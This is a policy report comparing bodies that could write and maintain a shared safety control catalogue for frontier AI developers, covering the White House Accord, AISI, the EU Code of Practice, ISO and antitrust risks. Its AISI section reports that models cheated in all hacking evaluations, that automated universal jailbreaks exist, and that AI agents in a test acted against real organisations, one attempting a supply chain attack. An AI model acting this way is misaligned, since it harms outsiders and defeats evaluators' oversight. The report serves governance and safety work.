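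Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

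Congress could still create a regulator for the Standards Authority to work under, much as FINRA works under the SEC. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations to verify models.

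A court ruling suggests that Congress could not give the industry body legal power without government oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private body can use government power unsupervised. A private AI body that could force a developer out of business would face the same challenge.

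### The White House Accord

The third route already has a signed agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in reports from December. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the FMF, are not among the signatories.

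The text takes up about a page. As Mascellino summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
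3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and both sets of auditors.

Only the first layer is about what the controls should achieve, and it is as general as the outcomes in NIST's AI RMF. The other three are about who checks the controls. A control catalogue could therefore complement the Accord by supplying the missing detail. At present, an auditor under the Accord could ask whether a company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, but would have no shared standard for how much is enough.

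The signatories set dates for this work on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the White House's list of what each company is to do:

| By | Each company is to |
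|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its commitments |

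The White House listed the commitments company by company and called the minimum standards "internal", which suggests that the six companies will not share one set. The most likely result is six documents, each written by the company it applies to. One company might require two people to approve access to its model weights while another requires only one, and both companies' auditors could truthfully report full compliance.

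The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could turn their separate minimums into a shared one after January. They have little time to do it before then, because there is only a month between the roadmaps and the standards. A company in a hurry will probably write down what it already does. To make the results easier to compare, the six signatories could at least agree on the headings and on a list of values that everyone must state, such as how often they review access or how fast they can stop an agent.

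The order of the dates is also a little awkward, because each company has to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired early could improve the standards by pointing out which drafts are too vague to check, but someone else should also judge whether any standard the auditor helped write is good enough.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success (Basu). The government task force following up on the Accord has taken a firmer tone on incidents, telling companies to report them and warning that "a failure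 to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies. This is probably the Accord, though the different name leaves some doubt. Both are voluntary commitments to self-regulation by the same kinds of parties, and Londono wrote two weeks after the Accord was signed. Londono considers the commitment a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

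### Choosing controls they already meet

The obvious objection to letting AI companies write the catalogue is that they would choose rules they already follow. Whether they do can depend as much on the voting rule as on their good intentions. Suppose five developers review access to their model weights every 7, 14, 30, 60 and 90 days respectively. If each has a veto, they will probably settle on 90 days, and nobody will have to change. If a simple majority can decide, the three strictest could set the limit at 30 days, and the other two would have to review access more often.

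Even the weak rule would stop the fifth developer from quietly moving to once a year, and would give newcomers a minimum to meet. The companies also have selfish reasons to want decent standards for each other. A disaster at one could lead to harsh laws for all of them, and a careful developer loses money if its rivals can save by being careless.

These incentives work best for cheap controls and for failures that the public would notice. They are weaker for a control that delays a profitable release, because every member gains from leaving it out and outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed it. An industry body could reduce the problem by publishing rejected proposals with the reasons for rejecting them, and by giving independent experts enough votes to affect decisions. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, while the FMF's board has only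 company representatives.

### Smaller, open-weight and Chinese developers

A few large companies could also write rules that suit their own business. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute is over who writes them (The Straits Times).

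Expensive controls are one way to exclude competitors. A large developer can pay outside experts to attack its filters for months, while a company with 50 employees might have to choose between that and its next model. The usual answer is to set baselines by risk, so that a small company with a modest model has fewer controls to meet. That doesn't help a small company with a very capable model, but a dangerous model needs safeguards however small the company that made it.

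Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, could face controls they cannot meet at all. A company that runs its model on its own computers can reasonably be required to monitor every conversation, but a developer cannot do this once thousands of strangers have copies. Closed developers might adopt such a control in good faith without noticing that it rules out open release. That may be the right decision for some models, but a body made up of the open developers' competitors should not make it alone.

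Under the reported plan for the Standards Authority, Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be left out of the first round of evaluations, though they could be added later if their models became capable enough (李). This would spare them some work at first, but they might also have no part in developing the first standards. Some people in the industry worry that the standards would become a barrier to entry.

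Chinese developers are further from the process. The FMF's members, the Accord's signatories and the three companies behind the Standards Authority are all American. A Chinese company could meet the FMF's technical definition, but joining would involve discussing its vulnerabilities with American rivals. It could still adopt a published catalogue on its own, though it is more likely to adopt controls that protect its secrets than those that mainly reassure Americans.

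### Making members comply

Weak enforcement is the most serious objection, because it applies to all three routes. The FMF does not require members to follow its guidance, the Standards Authority has announced no penalties, and the Accord relies on moral pressure. Mitch and colleagues rated a similar industry certification scheme and expected only medium-low security and compliance from it.

Industry standards can have force if companies must comply to get something they need. Shops follow the payment card industry's security rules partly because they need to accept cards. The firms with that kind of hold over AI developers are the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, but several also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do. They would have mixed motives as enforcers, and an agreement among them to cut off a competitor would raise serious legal problems.

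State law offers a better route. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that writes an industry control into its published safety framework must follow it or risk a penalty. The industry body would need no power of its own, only a public promise from its members to include the agreed controls in their frameworks, with the values filled in. California's Attorney General could then enforce those promises. But a developer could refuse to make the promise, or change its framework later.

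An accrediting body for auditors would also help, if it can withdraw accreditation. An auditor that passed a company with no working filter would then risk losing its other clients. But if the same companies pay the auditors and control the accrediting body, a strict auditor may be more likely to lose clients than a lenient one.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on standards also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge product standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, so developers could probably agree to review access to model weights every 30 days without much risk. A safety rule that also hurts a rival would be riskier.

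Two Supreme Court cases show how this can happen. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an official of a leading maker of boiler safety devices also served on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. The official helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The Court held the society itself liable, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

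In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The companies argued that they were in effect lobbying the government, since many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result.

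A rule that made it impossible to release model weights could lead to a similar case. The closed developers would have a strong defence if they had good evidence that no other control would prevent serious harm, but not if their emails showed that they wanted to get rid of cheap competitors. A careful record of the evidence for each control would therefore protect the companies that write the catalogue, as well as inform its readers.

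The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits a qualifying standards body's liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it notifies the government of its work. To qualify, the body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. A body run by three companies would struggle to show a balance of interests. The law also doesn't protect the companies that take part, so OpenAI or Google could still face triple damages.

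Close government supervision can provide stronger protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. The Standards Authority could not make that argument without a federal overseer. The president's signature on the Accord probably would not help, since Congress generally has to grant antitrust exemptions.

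Companies take less legal risk when they send their proposals to NIST, because the law generally protects attempts to persuade the government, including joint attempts by competitors. That gives developers a practical reason to supply drafts and evidence to a public author instead of adopting the final text among themselves.

The pace of development is the subject with the greatest antitrust risk. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. An agreement between competitors to delay new models would limit what customers can buy, so it is much closer than a password rule to the conduct antitrust law was written to stop. An industry catalogue should therefore leave out common release dates and limits on capability. Under the proposed SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three federal bills, CAISI could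 require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The companies would then be following a public rule instead of a private agreement.

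## Could an independent or international body build it?

None of the remaining candidates could write the whole catalogue well alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) knows a great deal about how frontier models fail, but it can't compel developers to act. The EU can compel them, and most of the leading developers have signed its code of practice, but the code is much more specific about security than about safety. The formal standards bodies can get a document accepted in most of the world, but this often takes years. The Partnership on AI (PAI) now looks like the weakest candidate.

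Whoever writes the catalogue needs technical knowledge, independence from frontier AI companies, access to their internal information, enough speed to keep up with new models, and a way to get the catalogue adopted. NIST is strongest on independence, and the Frontier Model Forum is strongest on knowledge and speed. Both have trouble with adoption, so another body could contribute most by improving it.

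### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016. It now has more than 100 partners, including universities, charities and news organisations. Philanthropic foundations fund it as well as companies, so it is less dependent on AI developers than the Frontier Model Forum is.

Partnership on AI (PAI) released its main work on powerful models, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), 11 days after Ee and colleagues suggested PAI as a possible author of the catalogue. A foundation model is a large general model that other companies can build products on. The first version of the guidance was a draft for public comment. PAI said in a press release that it had developed the guidance with civil society, academics and experts from Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere (Partnership on AI, 2023).

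A catalogue should copy the way PAI's guidance matches practices to a model's capability and planned type of release. A company selects both on PAI's website and gets a list of practices for that combination. The guidance has three levels of capability, the highest being frontier models. The types of release range from closed, where only the developer uses the model, to open, where anyone can download it. For frontier models, PAI advised developers to start with restricted access or a staged release before considering an open one.

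NIST's baselines for SP 800-53 don't distinguish between open and closed release. Frontier AI needs that distinction because some controls stop working once anyone can download a model. If a catalogue had separate baselines for each, an open-weight developer could face stricter testing before release in place of those controls.

In November 2024 Partnership on AI extended its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. The guidance pays particular attention to open models. Including hosting companies matters for these models because a host may be able to run a filter on a downloaded model when the original developer cannot.

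However, the individual practices are too general for a catalogue, so somebody would still have to write nearly all the controls. For example, PAI asks developers to "scan for novel or emerging risks" and to "practice responsible iteration". One developer could assign ten people to look for new risks all year and another could hold a single meeting, and an assessor would have no agreed basis for failing the second.

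PAI also has no way to get developers to follow its advice. Meta and Microsoft staff helped write the guidance, but this did not commit either company to following it. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from PAI, saying it had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes. The resignation came before the guidance, but PAI has gained no power over its members since.

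Partnership on AI's (PAI's) work on frontier models seems to have slowed. The newest item on the page for its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* workstream is a November 2024 post by Thalia Khan, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, which offered PAI's guidance as a model for the EU. PAI has continued to work on related subjects, and in September 2025 it published a report on detecting AI agent failures in real time. PAI could still be a useful reviewer, because its partners include people who would notice if a control on misuse also blocked journalists or medical researchers.

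### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff spend much of their time attacking developers' safeguards, so they learn which ones fail. AISI says they had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models by the end of 2025.

Several findings in AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* would affect the wording of a catalogue. The second column gives the author's own inferences:

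| What AISI found in 2026 | What a catalogue could do about it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data of open-weight protein models is effective, but may not survive further training | Warn that people who download the model may be able to undo this control |
| An automated technique can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems | Test filters with automated attacks as well as human experts |
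| Models cheated in all of AISI's evaluations of hacking ability | Have assessors read the records of a test, as well as the score |
| Raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability | State how much computing power a tested agent must have |

In October Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved closer to writing standards itself. The prime minister had promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Three weeks later AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argued that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as dangers now appear during development, before release. It called for new practices and controls, which AISI wants to develop with companies, other governments and technical bodies such as NIST's AI centre.

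AISI hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has therefore offered to do much of the technical work of writing a catalogue, but not to enforce it.

That restraint is partly because AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to them and their models. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and AISI has since made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but no law requires any of these companies to continue.

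Other governments can interfere too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report from September that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. That can be all the time a tester has before a release, but it is a minor delay for a body writing a catalogue, because the ways of breaking last month's filter are still informative. A permanent loss of access would be much worse, because AISI's knowledge would soon be out of date.

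Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think AISI could be an honest broker, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. That would help with readers in Paris or Tokyo who distrust documents from Washington. AISI has also had little trouble recruiting skilled staff, though it pays less than industry. Its budget is larger than that of NIST's AI centre, so it could more easily spare a drafting team.

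Members of Parliament want Britain to go beyond voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to restrict or halt a release. It points out that cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also calls for independent checks on safety claims and stronger controls on what companies do with a model before its release, both of which would require somebody to write detailed standards.

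New powers would have limits because, as the committee notes, most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer that disliked them could release it there late or not at all. Ministers have so far been more cautious than the committee. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they promised to consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, but left the details for later.

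AISI has also had a safety failure. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without being instructed to. AISI disclosed the incident, changed the security of its tests and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply chain attack. The catalogue should therefore cover outside testers as well as developers, since both run dangerous models with reduced safeguards. AISI now knows more about what those controls should prevent than most organisations that could write the catalogue.

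### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has come closest to giving frontier developers a common set of measures with legal weight. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is for developers of models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation.

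Independent experts wrote the Code. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They collected comments from about 1,000 participants and published three drafts. The work began in September 2024 and took just over nine months, finishing about ten weeks after the legal deadline. That was much faster than NIST's work on misuse, which suggests that a firm deadline matters at least as much as the number of people consulted.

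The companies could comment, but the chairs decided the wording. This arrangement is more independent than the Frontier Model Forum's, but companies still had some influence. The chairs held separate workshops for model developers, and campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave the industry privileged access.

In the safety and security chapter, developers make ten commitments. They write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, put safety and security measures in place, and report to the AI Office. The level of detail varies a lot:

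| Subject | What a developer undertakes | What an assessor would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Encrypt unpublished weights with at least 256-bit security | Whether the encryption is in place and where the keys are |
| Access to weights | Authorise each person and program explicitly, require multifactor authentication, and audit access at least every six months | The permissions and the dates of the audits |
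| Serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and within 5 days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights | The date the developer learned of the incident and the date of the report |
| Safety measures | Choose appropriate measures that withstand attack, such as filtering data or training the model to refuse | Whether the developer's choice was appropriate and how strong an attack it should withstand |

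The first three rows are nearly controls in the SP 800-53 sense, with the blanks already filled in. The Code also covers background checks, attempts by a model to copy itself, and outside security reviews. A developer may replace most of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Each developer also sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers it should expect.

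An assessor using the last row would still face most of the problems of testing for biological misuse. The chairs made much the same choice as Google did in its tiers. The Code could therefore supply a good part of the catalogue's security baseline and the headings for its safety controls, but it would not settle what a filter has to achieve.

The Code gets its force from the EU AI Act, much as SP 800-53 gets its force from the statute on federal information systems. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while companies that refuse to sign must show it by other adequate means. The Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself,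 so its AI Office has the legal access that AISI lacks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Even so, more of the leading developers backed the Code than would back the White House Accord a year later, and the Code had regulators to follow it up.

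CSIS found that the EU's rules also apply to more models than any current US state law, and to more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. That breadth gives whoever writes a shared catalogue more to draw on, but American officials who would accept a European control on encrypting weights may reject one on manipulation as a threat to free speech, and then distrust the rest of the document. The catalogue could put such subjects in a separate family, which each government could adopt or leave out.

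Requiring third-party evaluations was also controversial in Europe, as it had been in California and New York, and CSIS notes that the Act does not require them. Under the Code, developers use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could become important because there are few qualified evaluators.

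The Commission could ask the chairs, or their successors, to turn the Code into a full catalogue. They would have good access, legal backing and a record of finishing roughly on time. The main obstacle is that the US government is unlikely to adopt an EU document as its own standard, however sensible the controls, because NIST's AI centre has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

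### ISO, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI

Formal standards bodies avoid some of this rivalry because no single government controls them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, and each country's national body has one vote. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. ETSI, a European body that grew out of telecommunications, also has companies as direct members.

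They have already published or started several relevant standards:

| Standard | Date | Subject | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Covers any organisation, with no specific measures for frontier models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | A certifiable system for managing AI, with 38 controls in an annex | Leaves the company to assess its own risks and choose controls |
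| ETSI EN 304 223 | 2025 | Basic cybersecurity for AI models and systems | Useful against tampering and theft, but not written for misuse by customers |
| CEN-CENELEC drafts for the EU AI Act | Requested in 2023 | Mainly high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Mostly outside their scope |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known, partly because companies can be certified against it, as Anthropic was in January 2025. The auditor checks whether the company has a proper system for managing AI, including policies, named responsibilities and impact assessments. The auditor does not have to find out whether an expert can talk the model into helping with a pathogen, so a company with an excellent management system could still have a poor filter for such requests.

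General standards evidently leave room for frontier content, but others have had to add it. Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* describes guidance for developers of general-purpose models, designed for use with ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST AI RMF. One of the guidance's nine minimum practices is to use the results of the others when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. The companies left this link between testing and release out of their 2023 commitments.

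The caution comes partly from the voting rules. An ISO/IEC draft needs the support of two-thirds of the active committee members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If 30 countries vote and all are active members, eight can block a draft that the other 22 support. Few countries will object to a requirement to have "a process for managing access", but eight might well vote against a draft that allows no more than 20 people access to the weights.

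One big advantage of these rules is that China and the United States both take part in ISO's committee on AI, whereas Chinese developers have little part in the other efforts. Chinese and American experts could plausibly agree on how to log an agent's actions or report an accident, but they are less likely to share what they know about defending against each other's spies.

Speed is the worst problem. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months to develop a standard. CEN-CENELEC has been slow even when its standards were needed for a law. The Commission asked for standards under the AI Act by April 2025, the committees missed the date, and in October 2025 they agreed to let some late drafts skip the final vote.

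ETSI has been quicker. In May 2024 Britain's technology department, DSIT, consulted on a plan to write a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity and then turn it into a global standard. It received 123 responses and published the code in January 2025. ETSI published a technical specification in April and a full European standard at the end of the year, about 19 months after the consultation opened. Starting from a finished draft helped. AISI is proposing much the same route for frontier AI, with best practice first and formal standards later.

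But 19 months is still a long time for safety controls. Participants at a workshop on the British code warned that even a year-old risk assessment may be outdated, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*. Standards bodies are better suited to controls that have already stopped changing, such as encrypting weights or giving each agent its own identity. If ISO adopted those entries from someone else's catalogue, companies in many countries could write them into contracts, and the catalogue's author could keep revising the rest.

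### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are the author's own judgements. "Reach" means power to get the result adopted.

| | Technical knowledge | Independence from developers | Access to company information | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| AISI | High | High, though it needs their goodwill | High, but voluntary | Probably high | Low |
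| EU AI Office and the Code's chairs | Medium to high | High | High, by law | Medium | High in Europe |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | Medium | Medium, since company staff do much of the drafting | Low | Low | High, but slow to arrive |
| ETSI | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium to high |

AISI's rating for speed is the least certain, because it publishes research quickly but has never had to secure agreement on a set of controls. The EU has the fewest low marks and would be the obvious choice if all the main developers and governments accepted European leadership. They don't, so it is more practical to ask whether several bodies could share the work.

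### One body writes, another assesses

Dividing the work is common in security. FedRAMP, for example, relies on NIST's controls and on private assessors. A similar arrangement for frontier AI could use existing institutions.

If a newly discovered jailbreak got past the filters of three developers, AISI or NIST's AI centre would reproduce it and assess its severity. The catalogue's author would decide whether to change the control or only its test. An outside assessor would check that each developer had blocked the jailbreak by the deadline. If one had not, an EU or California regulator would decide whether it had broken the law. No single body would need the skills for all four jobs, and whoever set the deadline would not judge whether a company had met it.

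An international organisation already works on AI testing. In July 2026 this network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, but not China. If the network also agreed on how to test a filter, a developer would not need to repeat the test for every government. The network has existed only since 2024 and has no power over companies, so it is better suited to supplying test methods than to writing the whole catalogue.

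Independent scientists could review the evidence for each control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chairs, already does this in general terms, and its November update surveyed progress and gaps in safeguards and risk management. A similar panel could assign the catalogue's evidence grades. It would be less tempted than a developer to call a new filter proven, or than a government to drop a control because it was unpopular.

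The assessors would need much better access than most outside testers get. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators the same kind of access to a developer's systems, staff and documents that its employees have. The evaluators would start with how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. The heads of several frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments.

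An evaluator inside the company could see whether people actually use a control. Suppose the catalogue requires two people to approve any change to an agent's permissions. An annual visitor would see records showing two approvals for each change, but someone who worked there for months might notice that the second person approved every request within four seconds. However, that evaluator would know enough about the company's defences to be a security risk.

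Someone must then decide who is fit to be an assessor. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in sensitive settings, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. AISI would then not have to inspect every firm, but the role would go beyond its present remit as a research body, so ministers would have to widen that remit.

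Governments could start recognising the catalogue without a treaty. The EU already lets signatories of its Code use alternative security measures that achieve the same objective, so the AI Office could publish a list of catalogue entries it considers equivalent. A developer could then collect one set of evidence for both the Code and the catalogue. METR has done a little of this groundwork by comparing guidance from the Code and California's law with the safety policies of 12 companies.

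Mutual recognition between countries is possible but has limits. Under the Common Criteria scheme, licensed laboratories have tested security products such as firewalls and smart cards since the 1990s. A national authority certifies the results, and about 30 countries recognise the certificates. In 2014 the members restricted recognition mainly to the lower levels of assurance and to requirements they had written together. Recognition of frontier AI assessments would probably be limited in a similar way. France might accept an American assessor's finding that a developer encrypts its weights. It would have more doubts about a finding that the developer could keep out the most capable state hackers, since some of them work for the assessor's own government.

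Dividing responsibility also makes it easier to avoid. If thieves stole the weights of an approved model, the assessor could blame a weak control, the catalogue's author could blame a careless assessment, and the regulator could say it had relied on both. FedRAMP's approval of the Microsoft cloud product despite its reviewers' concerns is a warning. A shared scheme would need a rule on what happens after an unfavourable assessment, such as suspending approval until the developer has fixed the problem or a named official has publicly accepted the risk.

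Separate organisations would not always give independent opinions either. Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who co-wrote GovAI's proposal, were also vice-chairs for the EU's Code. Few experts are available, so the same people will probably help to write controls, design tests and advise regulators. That makes the work more consistent, but a mistake that most of them share could go unnoticed at every stage. Some of the reviewers should therefore come from fields such as aviation, hospital safety or banking, where people have spent decades finding out how approved systems fail.

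## Who would own the catalogue and keep it current?

Even if several bodies share the work, they have to settle who owns the text. The best arrangement is probably a catalogue that anyone may copy and adapt, with one public body deciding what goes into it and funding from more than one source. Most of the catalogue should be public. Keeping it current will be harder. NIST took more than seven years to get from Revision 4 of SP 800-53 to Revision 5, though it has since published an urgent control three weeks after releasing the draft.

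### Copyright, money and the final say

Ownership consists of four powers, which different bodies can hold. The table shows who holds each one for NIST's publications, ISO's standards and the CIS Controls. The CIS Controls are a free list of basic security measures from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit.

| | NIST publications | ISO standards | CIS Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
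| Copyright | None in the United States; free reuse elsewhere | ISO, often jointly with the IEC | CIS, which allows free non-commercial copying |
| Money for upkeep | Congress | Members' subscriptions and sales of standards | Memberships, services and grants |
| Final say on changes | NIST | National standards bodies, by vote | CIS, with advice from volunteers |
| Who may read the text | Anyone | Anyone who buys a copy | Anyone |

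Copyright affects who can adapt the catalogue as well as who can afford it. NIST's *Copyright, Fair Use, and Licensing Statements* allows people abroad to reprint its technical publications and build on them without paying. The SL5 Task Force could therefore write its overlay for frontier developers on top of SP 800-53 without negotiating a licence. The CIS licence lets people share the list but not altered versions of it, so a similar overlay would need permission.

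Under NIST's terms, outside authors may hold the copyright to some of the works NIST publishes. If a developer drafted the frontier AI catalogue's control on filters, it could later object when a rival adapted the wording. When contributors submit a draft, they should have to give up the right to object.

A frontier developer could easily afford ISO's prices, but they might stop a student or a local journalist from checking a company's claims. Charging for a document is also difficult when laws refer to it. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission had to give the public access to several toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law. If governments relied on the catalogue, an organisation that wrote it and depended on sales could face similar demands for public access.

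Public funding lets NIST give its work away, and no company can threaten to stop paying. But Congress can cut the budget or fail to pass one. NIST (2020) said that in a government shutdown it would decide at the time which online services to keep running. ISO depends less on any one government. CIS depends partly on income from customers who use its products to follow its list.

Upkeep need not be expensive. Five full-time editors would cost about $2.3 million a year, at the cost per employee that IFP assumed for the government's AI centre. Six developers could cover that for less than $400,000 each. They could commit the money for five years at a time to a fund that the government also pays into, so that they couldn't use it as leverage.

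Independence depends mostly on who has the final say. NIST reads every comment but makes the decision itself, so a company cannot get its way by sending more comments than its critics. Other agencies still have influence. Defence and intelligence bodies have worked on SP 800-53 with NIST since 2009, and in 2019 Revision 5 stalled, apparently over a disagreement between a White House office and other agencies. ISO spreads power across countries by having them vote, which makes the text more acceptable abroad but lets a minority block a strict control.

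The White House budget office, not NIST, decides when federal agencies must adopt a new revision. A frontier AI catalogue should keep this separation, because an editor who knows that a new control will bind companies next month has a reason to weaken it.

### Who may read it?

A public catalogue would let outsiders find its mistakes and let small developers use it without joining a membership group, but attackers could read it too. SP 800-53 has been public since 2005, and this has probably helped defenders more than attackers. An attacker who reads its control AC-6 learns that organisations should limit access, but not which administrator at a particular company has too much access.

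Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. The principle suits controls on model weights. For example, a rule that two people must approve access still works when thieves know about it. Filters fit the principle less well because nobody knows how to build one that stops every trick, and someone who obtains the test questions can see which tricks the testers missed.

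In their 2023 proposal, Ee and colleagues suggested restrictions on databases of attack techniques, but not on the catalogue. A list of ways to misuse a model is much more useful to a criminal than a list of duties for the company that made it.

The two overlap where a control needs a test. A sensible design would publish every control and put the dangerous details in restricted annexes. The examples below are the author's own:

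| Control | Public text | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve access to model weights | All of it, including how an assessor checks it | Nothing |
| A filter blocks help with biological weapons | The pass mark, the number of test attacks, who ran them and each developer's result | The attacks, and which ones worked |
| Monitors notice when an agent leaves its test environment | How quickly the developer must notice and respond | Kinds of activity that current monitors miss |

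US nuclear regulators have used a similar design for years. A public rule describes the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, and restricted documents give details such as the attackers' weapons. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models is similar in that a classified process is to decide which models it covers (Defense One, 2026).

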